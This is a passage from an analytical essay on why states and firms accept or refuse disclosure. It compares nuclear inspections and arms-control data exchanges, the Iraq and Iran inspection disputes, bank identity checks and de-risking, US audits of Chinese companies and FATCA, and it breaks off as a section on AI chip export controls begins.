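The finding about intelligence sharing is easier to believe than the one about nuclear facilities. Better protection directly removes a reason for states to withhold intelligence. Similarly, the United States gave the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia important intelligence once the tribunal had adopted new safeguards, which helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. The number of suspected nuclear facilities, however, could have fallen for many reasons. The IAEA's reforms began after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, at about the time the Cold War ended, and the agency soon gained new inspection powers as well. The fall still gives the theory some support, because more tips should, if anything, have increased the number of suspected facilities.

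### The cost of secret evidence

When an organisation relies on evidence it can't publish, outsiders have to trust its conclusions. The IAEA now judges a state by combining the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and other governments' intelligence (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). About a dozen states, led by Russia, resisted plans to extend this approach. Their objection was reasonable, because an accused government can't easily rebut a document it has never seen, though some of them probably wanted less scrutiny.

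A leak in 2012 showed why outside scrutiny matters. The Associated Press published a graph said to show Iranian calculations for a nuclear explosion, and physicists soon found a large error in it. The error did not prove the graph was forged, since weapons scientists also make mistakes. But a Carnegie Endowment article (2012) warned that the IAEA's credibility would suffer badly if it failed to vet and handle such material carefully. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both the organisation and the agencies that supply it, but considers it critical to effective verification.

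Suppliers of intelligence can also influence an organisation by choosing what to share. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other state does, and Carnegie and Carson argue that this has directed scrutiny towards countries such as Iran and away from American allies such as Pakistan. Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the IAEA has far fewer rights there, which weakens the comparison. Their more persuasive example is from 1978, when the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme and did not share them.

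Organisations can limit these problems by using intelligence only as a lead to evidence they can show. The Yugoslavia tribunal and the IAEA in Syria both did this. Foreign intelligence had identified the bombed building at Dair Alzour as a reactor, and in 2008 inspectors went there and collected particles of processed uranium themselves. Other governments could take that finding seriously without trusting the intelligence services that had pointed to the site. But the method depends on access, and Syria did not let the inspectors return after that one visit.

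## Inspections and data exchanges between military rivals

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from a distance, but the seismographs of the time couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Someone had to inspect the site to be certain. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year. The United States had once wanted twenty and came down to seven.

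Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs picked up 50 suspicious tremors in a year, inspectors chose among them at random, and a visit to a real test site always produced proof. If one tremor was a secret test, inspectors would have a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. If ten were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 50% with three visits and 81% with seven. Under either offer, inspectors would probably have missed a single test, but a long series would have been risky.

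The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspectors as likely spies. But he had already accepted three visits in principle, so fear of what inspectors might see on the four extra visits Washington wanted is unlikely to have been the only obstacle. He also believed that American negotiators had told him three would be enough, and he withdrew the offer after Washington insisted on more. The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 did not cover underground tests, so it needed no inspectors and required its members to disclose almost nothing. The two superpowers later carried out more than 1,000 underground tests.

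### Limits that needed no inspectors

The great powers had made a similar choice about warships after the First World War. The Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships without inspections. As Coe and Vaynman explain, a battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where spies and journalists could watch. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss a small excess in tonnage but expected to notice a large one.

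The Admiralty was also overconfident in thinking that nobody could really doubt the size of a ship's guns. After the treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, Japan built the battleship *Yamato* behind screens, and American intelligence was still underestimating the size of its guns during the war. Japan was no longer breaking any rule, but it had hidden something the treaties used to limit.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so outside observation was not enough to verify limits. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused them because they would have shown how far its military stocks had run down. In 1933, British ministers worried about what even a friendly France would learn. Britain had promised in the 1925 Locarno treaty to help defend France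 against Germany, and inspections would have revealed that it had little means of doing so.

Satellites later let rivals monitor each other's missiles, as open shipyards had let them monitor battleships. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, while the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. Under the 1972 agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. The Soviet Union's missile buildup probably mattered too. In 1964 it had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have kept it behind, but by 1972 it had caught up.

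SALT I avoided the need for inspectors by capping only what satellites could count. That included launchers but not warheads, and both countries then put several warheads on individual missiles.

### How the INF Treaty let inspectors in

The missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty were small and travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape detection by satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed inspections anywhere and at any time.

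When the Reagan administration proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, it may not have expected the Soviet Union to agree. Perkovich's *No Losers* describes how Richard Perle, an American official, persuaded President Reagan to make the proposal, partly because an administration that appeared to seek arms control could more easily get money for new weapons. The Soviet government accepted six years later, to general surprise.

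By then American officials had considered that their inspection proposal would give Soviet inspectors the same right to enter American factories, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether. The United States decided it could not accept its own proposal and looked for a narrower one.

Under the final treaty, each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories and could make a fixed number of short-notice visits to listed sites, starting at 20 a year. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray scanner at the gate that could tell the two apart without exposing the permitted missile's design. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged the risk acceptable.

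Soviet political leaders had stopped believing that their generals' objections were about security. The complete ban in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty also simplified the inspectors' work, because any banned missile would prove a violation and nobody needed an exact count. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended as scheduled in 2001, and Russia developed a banned missile only after that.

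### What New START exchanged

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in total, according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit. The two countries disclosed much more than they had under SALT, but within narrow bounds.

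| What each side disclosed | How often | What it could keep private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A database listing its missiles, launchers and bombers by type, place and individual identification number | Twice a year | The position of submarines at sea |
| Notices of changes, such as moving or scrapping a missile, and of missile launches | As they happened | War plans and targets |
| Bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers | Up to 10 inspections a year | The design of the warheads, which stayed under covers |
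| Storage sites, test ranges and similar places | Up to 8 inspections a year | Weapons the treaty did not limit |
| Data from missile test flights | Up to 5 launches a year, the same number for both | Data from all other launches |

The quotas add up to 18 inspections a year, the figure given in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened it with a cover over each warhead, so the inspectors could count the warheads but not study them.

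Inspecting even a few missiles was useful because they were chosen at random. Suppose a country secretly put an extra warhead on a fifth of its missiles. Opening one missile would have a 20% chance of exposing the cheating, and opening ten in a year would have an 89% chance. If the country cheated on only one missile in a hundred, ten inspections would catch it about 10% of the time, but it would have gained very little. In New START's first decade, the two sides carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged over 25,000 notifications, according to buzb.uz's *New START expires*.

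### Reciprocity as payment

In the earlier numerical example, a state rejected the leakier checks because it would lose 14.4 from them and membership was worth only 10. If the state could also inspect its rival, and valued what it learned at 5, membership would be worth 15, more than the 14.4 it would lose, so it would join.

Inspections and data exchanges between military rivals work only if what the two sides learn reassures them. New START mostly disclosed details about silos and bases that satellites had already found, while the weapons best able to survive an attack stayed hidden. If the treaty had revealed where each country's submarines were patrolling, both countries would have gained valuable information but also more reason to strike first.

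Reciprocity also meant that if one side stopped reporting, the other could respond simply by stopping too. It restrained what negotiators asked for, as the American retreat from "anytime, anywhere" inspections shows.

Inspections reveal more about a closed state than about an open one, even when both follow the same rules. During the Cold War, this led the United States to favour inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them. A closed state may therefore want something other than information in return for accepting inspections.

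### Russia's suspension and the end of the treaty

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, saying that Western sanctions and flight bans prevented its inspectors from travelling. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States soon stopped sending its own data and notifications.

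President Putin gave several reasons. He accused the United States of seeking Russia's defeat and objected that the treaty ignored British and French nuclear weapons. He also said the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while the United States was asking to inspect such bases. This last complaint is directly about disclosure, because Russia was at war and what American inspectors saw might have reached Ukraine.

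Bargaining is still the better explanation for Russia's suspension of New START. Russian officials tied their return to the treaty to a change in American policy on Ukraine, and redesigning the inspections could not have met that condition. Withholding data did not protect Russia's bomber bases either. Ukrainian drones struck bombers at several of them in June 2025, more than two years after Russia stopped reporting.

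Russia later offered to keep observing New START's main limits informally after the treaty ended. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply to the offer, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The day before, Russia's foreign ministry had said that neither side was still bound by obligations or "reciprocal declarations", as NTD reported in *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. President Trump said he wanted a better agreement that included China.

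The United States and Russia no longer inspect each other's nuclear forces or exchange lists of weapons. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe a 1988 agreement, separate from New START, to give advance notice of long-range missile launches. Both countries can still use satellites to count silos, but satellite images can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so estimates of how many are deployed will become less reliable.

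A replacement does not look close. Russian state media reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026)). Trump said that all three countries might allow inspections as part of cuts to their arsenals (Vedomosti's *Трамп не исключил инспекций ядерных арсеналов в США, России и Китае* (2026)). But Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said on 20 November that there were no grounds for expecting formal bilateral or trilateral talks (Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026)).

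### Why China refuses similar openness

China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear forces. Its main public reason is that it has only a fraction as many warheads as the United States and Russia, according to The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026). This objection is largely about unequal arsenals, so less intrusive inspections would not address it.

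A small arsenal also makes disclosure more dangerous. If inspections revealed the positions of 50 hidden missiles, a country with 400 would still have 350 that an enemy couldn't find, but a country with 60 would have only ten left to strike back with. Chinese officials have long argued that this is why transparency favours the strong.

The argument weakens as China's arsenal grows. Perkovich notes that China is rapidly expanding its missile force, partly so that more of it would survive an American attack. In 2021 independent researchers found about 300 new silos in commercial satellite images, so their locations are no longer secret, although outsiders can't easily tell how many hold missiles. If China resists transparency because it fears its missiles wouldn't survive an attack, it should become more willing to exchange data as it builds more of them.

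Some of China's behaviour looks more like bargaining. In 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. It also doesn't object to inspections on principle. In 1997 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours to limit forces near their shared borders, with data exchanges and inspections on both sides. That agreement covered ordinary troops in a defined strip of land, and no one's survival depended on keeping them hidden.

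### Iraq: documented misuse

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and created a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that it did. Iraq could not inspect any other country in return and had no right to withdraw. Throughout this period, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein.

Iraq's accusations of spying were at least partly true. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams. The agency also reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with people planning a coup, though this is less firmly established. In 1999 American officials told *The Washington Post* that their intelligence services had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

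Inspectors in Iraq needed access to the places where the regime was most vulnerable. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and a visitor could learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive, so inspectors could not question its staff about one job without learning about the other. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to Saddam's security.

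Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might also be protecting the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Outsiders had good reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years, until the defection of Saddam's son-in-law in 1995 helped to expose it. But the officials read too much into the refusals themselves. If, for example, a regime in Iraq's position would obstruct visits to palaces 95% of the time with hidden weapons and 80% of the time without them, someone who began with even odds that Iraq had weapons should have moved only to about 54% after one obstructed visit.

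After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. This is some evidence for the popular theory that he wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman dismiss that theory, citing Koblentz for the view that no evidence supports it, but that claim is too strong. A prisoner's explanation deserves some caution, but this one also describes a fear of disclosure, though to a different enemy.

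They also argue that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. But it was doubtful that complying would have freed Iraq from sanctions. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. A government has little reason to accept even a safe inspection if it expects to be punished either way.

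### Iran: mostly allegation

Since at least 2011, Iran has accused the IAEA of exposing its nuclear scientists to assassins. That year, an IAEA report on possible weapons work named one scientist, according to the American news programme Good Morning America. In January 2012, a bomber killed Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan, and an Iranian diplomat said he had recently met inspectors. The agency replied that it did not know him and had never released his name (Otago Daily Times, *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing*, 2012). Another scientist, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, was wounded by a car bomb in 2010, after the UN Security Council had publicly listed him for sanctions. None of this shows that the attackers got their information from inspectors.

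The accusations became more dramatic after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. An adviser to the speaker of parliament claimed that IAEA head Rafael Grossi had given Israel the names of scientists (Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025)). A senior member of parliament said that guards kept finding microchips in inspectors' shoes (Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025)). Iran had published documents that supposedly proved collusion, but the first ones released did not appear to deal directly with Grossi, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*.

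Iran's formal complaints were more restrained. In the letters collected in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran to the Agency* (2025), the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation accuses Grossi of complicity in the attacks and failing to condemn them, but not of leaking data. The best-supported breach of confidentiality in the dispute was Iran's. The agency said it had conclusive evidence that Iranian authorities had obtained and studied confidential agency documents (Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025)).

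The attackers hardly needed a leak to find the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, because their locations had been public for years. At Isfahan, Iran says the attacks hit a new enrichment plant whose exact location the IAEA still doesn't know. If so, the attackers either found it without information from the IAEA or hit it by chance.

### Access after the strikes

Iran passed a law on 2 July 2025 suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iranian state television said the suspension would last until nuclear sites and scientists were safe, according to the German broadcaster DW. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information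 about Iran's uranium.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. By June, inspectors had regained access to only one of 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). They returned to Bushehr in September and inspected nothing else in Iran that quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Nobody outside Iran has verified its 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% since the first strikes. Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

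Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also asked for confidentiality, citing a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. These details come from a confidential IAEA report that the Associated Press saw on the day member states received it (Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026)). The United States also sits on the agency's board and receives its reports officially. Iran can therefore argue that what inspectors record will spread beyond the agency, without having to prove that the inspectors are spies.

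Iran's uranium presents a harder problem than the centrifuges at Resende did. Brazil could hide its rotors and still let inspectors account for the nuclear material. In Iran, inspectors mainly want to know where the uranium is and how much remains, and an enemy planning another strike would want the same information. Iran cannot hide that information and still let inspectors do their work. Its fear that disclosure would help an enemy is reasonable, but a government moving uranium to a secret plant would give the same reason for withholding the information.

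Iran's refusal to open undamaged sites is harder to justify on these grounds. Most are research reactors and laboratories whose addresses the IAEA has long known, and inspectors visited many of them under the Cairo agreement. Withholding access makes more sense as bargaining or protest. Iran also has no right to suspend its basic safeguards agreement.

Coe and Vaynman thought in 2019 that monitoring Iran's declared plants carried little military risk, unlike giving inspectors easy access to its bases. The declared plants were later targeted in military strikes. No public evidence shows that inspections made the strikes more effective, but other governments may still conclude that being open did not protect Iran.

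### Features that made disclosure tolerable

New START had several features that Iraq's inspections lacked. Each side could inspect the other, so neither could demand access that it was unwilling to give. Inspectors counted missiles and warheads, whereas in Iraq they had to establish that there were no banned weapons anywhere in the country. Covers could hide most of the other secrets at a missile base, but not those in a palace or a security service. It's hard to say how much each feature contributed to success, because there are few cases and the successful treaties tended to have all of these features.

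The right to leave probably helped too. A member of New START could withdraw on three months' notice, so by joining it risked only the information it would reveal before leaving. This limited the danger because missiles move between bases and crews change their routines, which makes a two-year-old database a poor guide to an attack. The right to leave also made the treaty less valuable, since each side knew the other's reports could stop just when relations were at their worst, as Russia's did. It protects a state much less when a single inspection reveals enough to act on. If inspectors found Iran's uranium, Iran could expel them the next day, but it would still have to move the uranium before anyone acted on the discovery.

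## Identity and audit requirements in banking and stock markets

In finance, private companies do much of the checking, and they can turn away customers they decide aren't worth the effort. Someone willing to disclose everything can therefore still be excluded, whereas a state that refuses inspectors has usually made that choice itself.

### How a bank checks a customer

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects every country to impose know-your-customer rules on its banks. The bank first identifies the customer. A person gives a name, address and date of birth and shows a document such as a passport, and a company hands over its registration papers. The bank then checks these details against independent records and lists of people under sanctions.

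If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Many countries set the ownership threshold at about 25% of the shares. If a woman owns half of a holding company that owns 60% of a shop, her indirect share of the shop is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, so the bank has to identify her. If five unrelated people each owned 20% of the shop, none would reach the threshold, and the bank would usually record a senior manager instead.

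The bank then rates the risk. A pensioner with a savings account gets a light check, while a foreign minister's son has to explain where his money came from. Once the account is open, software compares the payments with what the bank expected. If a café that predicted takings of $20,000 a month starts receiving $300,000 from abroad, an employee looks into it and, if still suspicious, sends a report to a government financial intelligence unit. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report, so an innocent customer can't correct a mistake in it.

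The check for a company's real owner is easy to defeat if other firms don't keep proper records. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies discreetly. They sent more than 7,400 emails to nearly 4,000 firms around the world that form companies for clients. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries. The experiment did not test banks, which may be more careful, but a bank trying to identify the owner of a shell company depends partly on what such firms know.

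### Customers who stay away

People with something to hide often move to wherever the checks are weakest. In 2009, the G20 governments pressed tax havens to sign treaties requiring them to hand over information about suspected tax evaders on request. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) found in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* that when a haven signed a treaty with a country, deposits held there by that country's residents fell by about 11% compared with deposits not covered by a treaty. Most of the money seems to have gone to havens with fewer treaties, and very little went home.

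Other people lack the documents they need to open an account. In the World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2017*, a survey of about 150,000 people in more than 140 economies, roughly a fifth of adults without an account gave this as a reason. But people could give several reasons, and about two-thirds said they had too little money to need an account, so easier paperwork alone would probably have brought in far fewer than a fifth. In India, the share of adults with an account rose from 35% in 2011 to 80% in 2017, after the government introduced a digital identity system that banks could use for their checks. The government also ran a campaign to open free accounts, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the identity system. Nearly half of the accounts were inactive.

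Privacy as a motive is harder to measure. In a 2019 survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, about a third of households without a bank account said that avoiding banks gave them more privacy, but fewer than one in ten called it their main reason for not having an account. Some who cited privacy may have been hiding income from tax authorities or creditors, and a survey can't separate them from people who simply dislike being watched.

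### Customers whom banks drop

A bank can also choose to drop lawful customers. Suppose a bank would earn $20,000 a year from a money transfer company but spend $15,000 a year checking it, because the company sends money to risky places. Each year, the bank also faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 million fine for letting a criminal payment through, an expected cost of $10,000. The bank would lose $5,000 a year on average, so it closes the account, even though the company is probably honest and would answer any question the bank asked.

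Bankers call this de-risking. Protecting the customer's secrets would not help, because it was the bank that refused. Cheaper checks would help. If the bank could check the company for $8,000, it would earn $2,000 a year and keep the account. A rule that spared a bank the fine if it had done its checks properly would also help. Cloud companies would face much the same calculation if governments held them responsible for what their customers did with AI chips.

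The World Bank published two surveys in 2015. For *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking*, it asked 110 banking authorities, 20 large international banks and 170 smaller ones about correspondent banking relationships, in which one bank makes payments abroad on behalf of another. About half of the authorities and 75% of the large banks reported a decline in these relationships. The other survey covered 82 money transfer companies in the G20 countries, and 28% of the companies and 45% of their agents said they could no longer get banking services.

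These figures show that access was shrinking but don't prove that customer checks were the cause. Banks were also cutting unprofitable business after the financial crisis, and companies that had lost their accounts had more reason to answer. A 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, gives more direct evidence because GAO asked a sample of banks why they had closed accounts. About 80% of those near the Mexican border had closed accounts for reasons linked to money-laundering risk.

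Whole countries can suffer in the same way. The FATF keeps a public "grey list" of countries with weak controls. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found that after a country was added to the list, the number of payments coming in from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number going out did not change. Foreign banks had apparently become warier of the country's customers in general, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

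The FATF says that cutting off whole classes of customers goes against its standards, which call for banks to judge customers case by case. But banks can pay very large fines for accepting the wrong customer and are rarely penalized for rejecting a good one, so such guidance alone is unlikely to change much.

### Chinese companies and American audit inspectors

In stock markets, the intermediary is the auditor, which examines a company's accounts and keeps working papers such as contracts, bank confirmations and interview notes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US regulator that Congress created in 2002, reads samples of these papers to check whether auditors have done their job. From the papers, its inspectors also learn about the company's business and sometimes about its dealings with the state.

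The PCAOB inspects audit firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for two decades China was the exception. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), China's securities regulator restricted access to audit papers in 2009, citing national security. A pilot inspection programme began in 2016 but soon reached an impasse.

Companies and auditors could not resolve this conflict themselves. Even if a Chinese company was willing to show its papers, its auditor would have broken Chinese law by handing them over and could have broken American law by withholding them. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for withholding papers, and four of them each paid $500,000 to settle it in 2015.

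Congress then passed a law that penalized the companies themselves, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, in 2020, not long after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted to about $300 million in invented sales. A company would lose the right to trade on American exchanges if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened this to two years, the period given in a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was blocking its inspections. The 15 audit firms affected had recently signed reports for 191 companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion.

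This was a serious threat because the American stock market was worth $52.2 trillion in 2022, which the Congressional Research Service puts at 2.6 times the markets of China and Hong Kong combined. Chinese companies made up only about 2.5% of the American market, so their exclusion from it would have done much more harm to them than to American investors.

China made a first concession in April 2022, when it proposed to scrap its requirement that Chinese regulators conduct most of the on-site inspections, as The Daily Star reported in *China to remove hurdle to Sino-US audit cooperation*. According to Lau (2022), in *The ‘writing is on the wall’ for ‘Chimerica’ on U.S. stock exchanges*, China also reportedly wanted most private companies to open their books, while state-owned companies and technology firms with sensitive data would be shielded. American officials insisted on full access to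 all of these companies.

On 12 August, five state-owned companies together worth $318 billion, including PetroChina and China Life Insurance, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They had little to lose, since all five kept their listings in Hong Kong and mainland China. Their American shares also traded thinly, and PetroChina had never raised further capital in New York after listing there, according to Prothom Alo's *Five Chinese companies to delist from NYSE amid US tensions*.

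### What the 2022 agreement allowed

The two governments signed an agreement two weeks later. Under its three main terms, set out in a PCAOB fact sheet, the inspectors alone would choose which audits to examine, they would see complete audit papers and keep what they needed, and they could interview everyone involved.

China won some protection in return. The inspectors could view certain sensitive information only on the spot, and China required them to work from Hong Kong. Chinese officials would hand over the documents and take part in the interviews. The Congressional Research Service warned that this might let China slow the inspections or influence what inspectors saw. It also noted that the two governments had described the agreement differently.

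The PCAOB tested the agreement that autumn. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect eight audits by two firms. It chose from the types of audit that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. In December the PCAOB concluded that it had received everything it asked for, without redactions. It reported in 2023 that in seven of the eight audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

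After signing, China's securities regulator said that audit papers "generally do not contain state secrets", according to CFO Brew's *The US and China say they’ve reached agreement on audits* (2022). This casts doubt on the national security grounds the regulator had used to justify restrictions since 2009. For most companies, the dispute seems to have been about whether a foreign regulator could give orders inside China. Routing the documents through Chinese officials eased that concern, though China probably would not have settled without the threat of delisting.

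The secrecy concern may have been genuine for some state-owned companies. Analysts suggested at the time that the five had sensitive information that China didn't want inspectors to see, and that their departure made an agreement easier. Low trading volumes would also explain why they left. Two state-owned airlines followed in early 2023, and by 2025 no Chinese state-owned company remained on an American exchange, according to Benzinga. The PCAOB therefore won full access partly because some of the companies with the most to protect and the least to gain from a listing had left. The total number of listed Chinese companies doesn't show this. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges* (2025) counted 286 companies worth $1.1 trillion in March 2025, 21 more than at the start of 2024.

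### The audit agreement in 2026

The PCAOB's inspections continue, and its staff now work in mainland China as well. In October 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched his staff carry out inspections in Shanghai, as Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported. He was the first head of the organisation to visit mainland China.

Access still depends on China's cooperation. Since October 2024, Chinese rules have required accounting firms to store their audit papers on the mainland and get approval before sending any abroad (Caixin Global, 2024). In February the SEC chairman told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether access was robust (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

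Meanwhile, the reward for cooperating has become less certain. In July 2026, two Republican lawmakers asked the SEC to restrict access to American markets for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military, as Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) reported. A company can't get off that list by showing inspectors its audit papers. Chinese companies may come to expect punishment whatever they disclose, as Iraq did under sanctions.

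Only two mainland Chinese companies completed American listings in the first half of 2026, and together they raised $59.5 million. The audit dispute can't easily explain this, since inspectors had had access for more than three years. Wu (2026) found in *Why do mainland Chinese firms refuse to give up on Wall Street* that demand has not disappeared. More than 50 companies were waiting in July for China's permission to sell shares in the United States, and one investment officer said that other exchanges could not easily match the American pool of global investors.

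### How the United States made foreign banks report

The United States used a similar threat against banks almost everywhere. Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, foreign financial institutions must identify their American customers and report those customers' balances and income every year, or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States, such as dividends and interest. A bank with $1 billion in American securities paying 4% would lose $12 million of the $40 million they earn each year. It could sell the securities, but few other markets are large enough to replace the American one.

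Many countries' privacy laws barred banks from sending customers' details to a foreign tax authority, so banks faced the same kind of conflict as Chinese auditors. The United States resolved it through agreements with more than 100 jurisdictions. In most of them, banks report to their own government, which passes the information on. The United States sends back less than it receives, and it has not joined the similar system that most other financial centres set up among themselves. Military rivals would be unlikely to accept such an unequal exchange, but no bank wanted to lose access to dollar assets. A penalty on states outside an AI agreement would need to threaten them with a comparable loss.

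Hundreds of thousands of institutions registered under FATCA, and the law seems to have changed some taxpayers' behaviour. De Simone, Lester and Markle (2020), in *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, looked for Americans who had been investing in their own stock market through tax havens to avoid tax. After FATCA took effect, investment in American shares from the havens fell by $7.8–15.3 billion relative to investment from other countries. But they found signs that some people had moved their money into art and housing, which banks don't report.

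In 2018 the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service reported that the agency had spent nearly $380 million on the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) and was still not prepared to enforce it. Many of the records banks submitted lacked valid taxpayer numbers, so they were hard to match with tax returns. Banks and their customers bore the costs of disclosure before the government could get much of the benefit.

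### Americans whom foreign banks turned away

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so the law also applies to people who left as infants and may not think of themselves as American. Such customers are rarely worth keeping for a small foreign bank. A bank that earns $300 a year from each of 200 such customers takes in $60,000. If reporting on them costs $150,000, it would save money by closing their accounts, although it must still check whether new customers are American.

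Banks in Switzerland, Germany and elsewhere turned Americans away, but nobody has a reliable count. The GAO reported in 2019 that Americans abroad had lost accounts or had trouble opening them. Its evidence came partly from interviews and small focus groups, which can't show how common the problem was. It also found that the number of people giving up American citizenship rose from 1,601 in 2011 to 4,449 in 2016. FATCA probably contributed, though some of them may have wanted to escape the taxes rather than the reporting.

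The agreements include one modest remedy, which lets some small banks with mainly local customers avoid most of the reporting, but only if they don't discriminate against Americans who live in their country. This gives the banks a reason to keep lawful customers whom it would otherwise be cheaper to drop. Since 2016, European Union law has also given legal residents a right to a basic payment account, but not to a mortgage or an investment account, so a bank can still refuse Americans either one.

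## Disclosure demands on AI chip buyers, cloud customers and AI developers

Since 2007, the United States' Validated End-User (VEU) programme has let some foreign buyers of controlled technology import approved goods without a separate export licence for each purchase. In return, the companies let American officials vet them in advance and review their sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, opened the programme to companies in China and India. It approved the first five, all in China, in October 2007, and membership seems never to have gone much beyond a dozen.

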